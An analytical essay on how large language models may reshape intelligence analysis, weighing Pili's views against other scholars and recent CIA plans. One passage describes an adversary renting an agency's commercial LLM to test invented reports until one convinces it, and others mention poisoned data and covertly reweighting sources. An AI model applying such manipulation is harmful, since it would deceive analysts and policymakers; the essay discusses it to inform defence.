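Values do enter the analyst's own work in deciding how likely an attack must be to justify a warning. If the minister considers an attack without warning nine times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified when the probability of attack exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If she considers it only three times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. An estimate of 20 per cent justifies a warning in the first case but not in the second. A machine can calculate the threshold, but the minister should supply the weights. If nobody asks her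 for them, the analyst or the machine's developers will in effect use their own, perhaps without noticing.

Pili's other reason for calling intelligence political is that opponents fight back. He credits the point to the historian Michael Warner, who was quoting the scholar Abram Shulsky in *Wanted* (2002). Warner himself thought that secrecy defines intelligence, because the work fails if its foreign subjects notice it and change their behaviour. Pili does not mention that an opponent who learns which commercial LLM an agency uses can rent the same model and test invented reports on it until one is convincing. The opponent can't test reports on the agency's analyst in this way. The agency can run the same trials first, but the opponent can still succeed if the agency fails to block even one trick that works.

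### Telling the policymaker how sure to be

Pili writes in his HAL article that information must reach the customer on time and in a format the customer can digest, but he says little about how an analyst should word confidence for a policymaker and does not discuss confidence levels. His distinction between accuracy and reliability nevertheless implies that a good forecasting record, though evidence that a machine's probabilities are accurate, does not show how much confidence any one judgement deserves.

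Suppose three reports say that the president has approved an attack, and each has a one-in-five chance of being false. If they come from unrelated sources, the chance that all three are false is below 1 per cent. If they all come from the same source, it is 20 per cent. A minister relying on these reports needs to know that there is only one source, and a machine that counted three would mislead her even if its arithmetic were correct. By Pili's reasoning, an analyst would also have to check the machine's "high confidence", like its other outputs, and be able to justify it when the minister asks what it is based on.

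Published tests suggest that LLMs are weak at assessing sources. John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a graduate of its programme, evaluated output from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with support from ODNI. They rated the output on ODNI's scale for tradecraft standards and compared the results with those of human analysts. According to the university's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, to express uncertainty, and to distinguish facts from assumptions and judgements. They did best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and implications, and clear and logical argument. The university's summary does not include scores or the size of the gap between the models and the human analysts.

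The models' weak results fit Pili's worries about sources, but their strong results are harder to reconcile with his view that machines were good at analysis, in the sense of taking information apart, and incapable of synthesis. The university describes the tasks the models did badly on as requiring "disaggregation", which is analysis in this sense. Gemini and Copilot did better at setting out rival explanations and drawing implications, which is closer to what he calls synthesis, than at separating what a source reported from what the writer had assumed.

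A newer test comes from computer security, where analysts try to work out who is behind an attack. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows their work through three stages: sorting incoming articles, searching for more information and drafting a report. For the drafts, it tests whether models can extract technical traces of an attack and match the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of methods, and applies criteria from human experts. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey published in July, models could produce structured drafts in the earlier stages, but none wrote reports good enough for analysts to accept when attribution was complex. They struggled to distinguish attackers who use similar methods and to communicate confidence without misleading the reader.

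Developers have since improved on the models in both tests, so these failures may not be permanent, but agencies still lack an agreed way to find out. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask how anyone could verify that an LLM meets the standards, given that it may invent sources and answer the same question differently each time. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, one problem analysts now face in practice is how much confidence to attach to machine-generated insights.

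One possible test is to give a model the river file twenty times, then twenty more times with a note that the source with the cousin is a plant. The model's stated confidence should barely change within each batch. In the second batch, it should stop relying on the source's story and reconsider the flight records that seemed to support it.

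## The analyst's future role according to Pili and other scholars

Pili expects analysts to remain, but to do a different job. In his view, they will judge whether a machine's output is plausible, supply the values the machine works from, take responsibility for the result, and learn to build the machines themselves.

The plausibility check follows from his Bach example, in which only someone with knowledge from outside the database could catch the error. Pili also thinks that people must judge whether machines can compute, because nothing else on Earth understands what a number is. This argument is less convincing now that a computer has checked every step of the Riemann proof. An agency is more likely to need people for a looser check, in which an analyst notices that an answer does not fit what she knows about the neighbouring president, even though the machine derived it correctly.

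Pili writes that only humans can change a machine's perspectives, values and rules, but he does not list the decisions that people should therefore make themselves. Wayne McCool, a former senior executive in US intelligence, is more specific. He said that AI cannot provide values-based judgements and should have no part in choosing targets or justifying force, according to *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), a conference report from NSDPI, an institute at the University of Virginia.

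Pili fears that officials will be tempted to replace human responsibility with a system they consider more accurate. He adds that politicization would then be harder to detect. An official who wants to hear that the president is bluffing must pressure a human analyst, who may object or talk to a journalist. With a machine, the official could have a technician change the weight it gives to one source, and readers of the assessment would not notice. But putting an analyst's name on the assessment helps only if she has time to examine it. If she must approve forty machine-written assessments in an eight-hour day, she has twelve minutes for each, and her role is mainly to take the blame if one is wrong.

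Pili thinks analysts must build machines to survive. He worries that people are already being selected by their ability to use and reprogram machines, which only a limited number have. In 2021 this meant that analysts should learn to program. Now an analyst can ask an LLM for a program that compares a source's claims with flight records. Many more people can therefore make tools, but an analyst who cannot read the program only has another machine whose output needs checking.

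### Why institutions may favour machines anyway

Pili recognises that institutions may need analysts and still not pay for them. He calls investment in machines "an easy bet" because equipment improves step by step, its results are visible, and one generation can leave unfinished work to the next. People bring emotions, weaknesses and arguments, and the benefits of their work are not always measurable. Scholars also still disagree about which skills an analyst needs and how to teach them, so a training budget is harder to defend than a software budget.

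He illustrates this with a politician who must choose between finding a universal definition of peace and developing a supergun. He points out that states have built missiles that can destroy a city within minutes but have never come close to agreeing on what peace is. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of training, because an agency can train its analysts without anyone else's consent, while peace requires rivals to agree. Measurement is also less of an obstacle than Pili suggests, at least for forecasting, because an agency could score analysts on the same questions before and after a course.

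Recent news from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) fits part of his forecast. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). No one helped write that report, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects all of the agency's analytic platforms to include AI "coworkers" within two years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA is clearly investing in machines, but the number of projects doesn't show how that investment compares with spending on training, so it remains unclear whether analysts are losing out.

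Ellis said that the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking but would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, so drafting them is a central part of the analyst's job. A draft also affects which explanations the analyst considers. If the machine's draft lists an exercise, a bluff and an attack as explanations for the bridges, she may weigh all three carefully and never ask whether the army is moving against its own president.

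### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Pili uses Stanislav Petrov as his model of the person an institution would need. In September 1983, Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack, which may have prevented Soviet retaliation. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

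Pili asks whether we would find someone like Petrov in a similar situation today, and whether we would trust ourselves over the latest technology. He thinks it unwise to leave this to luck. He also warns that human control becomes dangerous when the people exercising it are too inexperienced to judge whether a computer has made a mistake.

One incident that ended well can't show that people are generally better judges than machines. Another officer on the same shift might have believed the computer. An LLM with a general knowledge of nuclear strategy could also flag a five-missile attack as odd, as Petrov did. Petrov mattered because he had evidence from outside the satellite system and was in a position to act on his doubts. Analysts will be in that position only if their agency gives them the underlying reports and does not punish them for delaying a machine's warning.

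### The analyst as curator

Pili's main opponents on the analyst's future are Nick Hare and Peter Coghill, scholars and former practitioners who published *The future of the intelligence analysis task* in 2016. He does not consider them full triumphalists. In the passages he quotes, their argument is largely about cost. They say the human brain was the cheapest, fastest and most versatile instrument for many information storage and processing tasks until microprocessors spread and storage became almost free. They therefore expect tools to filter, categorize, abstract and visualize data before any of it reaches an analyst.

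The analyst, who used to carry the relevant facts in her head, becomes a "curator" or "librarian". Hare and Coghill welcome her distance from the data because it lets her consider the data's significance "from a loftier perspective". They predict that her role will "fit around the machinery", as a fighter pilot's or a car mechanic's does today.

Pili agrees with these scholars that analysis will survive because customers need it and that machines will do more of the work. His advice that analysts learn to create machines even brings him close to the idea of the curator, whom he describes as more like a software engineer than a scientist. But he rejects the curator's distance from the reports. He considers the librarian vision "not entirely sustainable" unless we accept a perilous path, because someone who sees only what the tools present cannot tell when the tools are wrong. In the river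 case, a filter that sorted reports by title would have discarded the phone call about cancelled leave, and the curator would not have known there was anything to look for.

The comparison with a mechanic also supports Pili's position more than Hare and Coghill's. A mechanic starts with the diagnostic computer but can open the bonnet when the reading makes no sense.

Still, Hare and Coghill are right that no analyst can read everything. An agency might compromise by having analysts read a random sample of what the tools discard. Suppose a filter discards 10,000 reports and an analyst reads 200 of them. If she finds nothing relevant, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the discarded reports are relevant, but that could still be almost 150 reports. If only one discarded report matters, she has a 2 per cent chance of drawing it. She can use sampling to estimate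 how well the filter works in general, but it is a poor way to find the phone call. She would do better to search the discarded reports with a question of her own, such as whether this army has cancelled anyone's leave.

### Skills before tools

Pili cites Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard for the view that people matter more than equipment. For RAND's *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), they interviewed members of the US intelligence agencies, whose opinions of tools ranged from "the best thing since sliced bread" to "evil and nefarious". Treverton and Gabbard complained that research and development too often meant tools, which they considered helpful but not essential. They gave priority to training, policy and leadership.

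The interviews complicate Pili's forecast that institutions will always favour machines when they spend money. Five interviewees said that their agencies had no budget or ability to develop tools suited to their needs. Two others, from military intelligence centres, had a great many tools. One of them said that tools, rather than problems or sources, drove the analysis there, which is closer to the future Pili fears.

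Treverton and Gabbard were also judging much weaker machines. They report that the best program from TIPSTER, a joint text-processing project of government, industry and universities, was 96 per cent accurate on relatively simple tasks with news stories, but only 56 per cent accurate when it had to identify events of interest and merge the details of each into a single output. An analyst who would have to correct almost half of a program's answers has good reason to prefer a training course. Their ranking may not apply to LLMs, and Treverton himself has been impressed by ChatGPT. He asked it to write about AI tools for analysts as he would assess them, and gave its answers an A− or B+.

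Pili finds a different kind of support in Mark Lowenthal, a former Assistant Director of Central Intelligence for Analysis and Production, according to Just Security's contributor profile *Mark M. Lowenthal*. Writing in 2008, after the failures over 11 September and Iraq, Lowenthal called analysis an intellectual process that needs standards and guidelines but cannot guarantee the right answer. He expected occasional losses because intelligence "is human and it is difficult". Pili infers that analysts' mistakes are no reason to replace them with machines. But Lowenthal was discussing what one may fairly demand of analysts, and he assumed that people would do the work, which is what Pili has to prove.

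Lowenthal's point applies more directly to the CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Such a check can catch a missing description of a source, but an assessment that meets every standard can still be wrong about whether the president is bluffing.

### Newer proposals for dividing the work

LLMs have since prompted more detailed proposals. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) describes three phases in which AI develops from a tool into a collaborator and then a strategic partner. Rachel Grunspan, a retired CIA officer who directed the agency's Digital Futures office, wrote it with two strategists from the agency. Robert Dover of the University of Hull concentrates on present uses in his essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. Philip Baxter, who, like Pili, teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University, considers the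 effect on analysts in another Centrum Balticum essay. *Artificial intelligence for intelligence analysis* (Goodall, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) covers only research on preventing violent extremism.

| Writers | Work for machines | Work for people | Main reason for keeping people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pili | Calculation; drawing out what the data contain | Synthesis, plausibility checks, values, responsibility | Machines' inability; need for a check |
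| Hare and Coghill | Filtering, categorizing, abstracting, visualizing | Curating tools; judging significance | Better use of analysts' time |
| Grunspan and colleagues | Data processing, later also monitoring events and developing strategies | Oversight, ethics, final decisions | Accountability |
| Dover | Finding patterns and outliers; examining transcripts | Finding machines' errors; handling human sources | Machines' current weaknesses; loss of skill |
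| Baxter | Finding gaps in logic; masking sources' identities | Critical thinking | Loss of skill |
| Goodall and colleagues | Measurement, forecasting, modelling of networks and groups | Supplying theories; limiting interventions | Weak results from profiling |

Grunspan and colleagues give machines a much larger role than Pili would. In their last phase, AI helps devise strategies to shape what adversaries do, and people keep the final decision even though the machine may be better at the analysis. Technical progress therefore threatens their case for people less than it threatens his. But keeping the final decision with people fits poorly with the rest of their plan, in which AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries and small teams act without referring decisions upward. People would have less to decide as such a system became faster.

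Their second phase has a more immediate problem, because they want AI to consolidate information from many sources and to "synthesize new data to fill gaps". In the river case, the analyst's confidence was low partly because cloud covered the army's rear area. A system that filled this gap with a plausible estimate would have hidden a reason for doubt without adding any evidence. If agencies use such estimates at all, they will have to label them so clearly that nobody mistakes them for observations.

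Dover is closer to Pili on the need for checking, though he thinks the analyst's main job is already becoming to find the machine's errors. He wants agencies to attach a testable log to each phase of an assessment and to test the system against poisoned data. He therefore expects that using LLMs will require more skill from analysts and save no labour in the short to medium term. His prediction contradicts the usual business case for automation, but it may not hold for every task. Having an LLM translate a thousand intercepts saves a lot of work even if an analyst has to check fifty of the translations.

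Dover also considers training an LLM to respond as a Finn would, so that analysts could test how the Finnish public might receive different messages. He warns that one model would probably reproduce stereotypes, and that even many models, covering different ages, regions and levels of education, might miss too much. He still thinks such a simulator could give analysts more empathy and make them less prone to assume that foreigners think as they do. Pili treats understanding other people as an advantage humans have over machines, whereas Dover proposes using a machine to help analysts with it because they are often bad at it.

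Baxter argues that analysts, who are supposed to check the machines, will gradually lose analytical rigour if they hand over their thinking to them, however much the algorithms improve. He cites early research suggesting that heavy reliance on such tools impedes critical thinking. He still wants agencies to use AI, because other countries will, but he wants them to choose tools that support analysts without replacing their critical capacities.

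Loss of skill is a serious objection only if someone will need the skill later. Analysts will need to weigh sources without help if an adversary has fed the machine false reports, or if the network fails during a crisis. Baxter's worry thus depends partly on Pili's claim that machines will go on needing human checks, and it also makes that claim harder to act on. The experienced analysts who could catch a machine's error as Petrov did learned by reading raw reports and having supervisors criticise their drafts in detail. If machines do the drafting, an agency may have to give recruits some of that work for practice, for example by having them write down their own judgement before they see the machine's.

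Goodall and colleagues discuss attempts to identify future extremists, a task that both people and software have done badly. Researchers have long relied on demographic data, ideological labels and behaviour that appears late in radicalisation. This has worked poorly, partly because most people who engage with extremist content never become violent. Suppose that 100,000 people read such content and ten of them will attack someone. A program that flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags will attack someone.

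Goodall and colleagues would rather use AI to test psychological theories about why a minority turns to violence. They would use LLMs to help measure individuals' behaviour, network models to trace who influences whom, and simulations to explore how groups mobilize. Their argument gives Pili only limited support. It confirms that large amounts of data do not explain what people do, but a human profiler with the same error rates would raise just as many false alarms.

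Galascione (2023) does not expect a stable division of labour between analysts and computers. His paper *An Inevitable Future?*, subtitled "The End of Human Intelligence Analysis" and first written for internal readers in 2020, responds to an article on the future of analysis by Joseph Gartin, whom Pili also quotes. Gartin envisaged analysts using better computer tools to produce finished work for customers. To Galascione this sounded like an idealized version of the present, with the same basic job, and he regarded it as only a step towards the real future.

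Policymakers may also change the analyst's role without waiting for the agencies. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the NSDPI conference that she doubted whether many policymakers understand or care about tradecraft. She said that leaders frustrated at not seeing the sources and methods behind an assessment may turn to their own LLMs as trusted advisers. The minister in the river case could ask her LLM whether the neighbouring army is about to attack. Its answer could draw on the exercise announced in the state newspaper, but not on the intercepted phone call.
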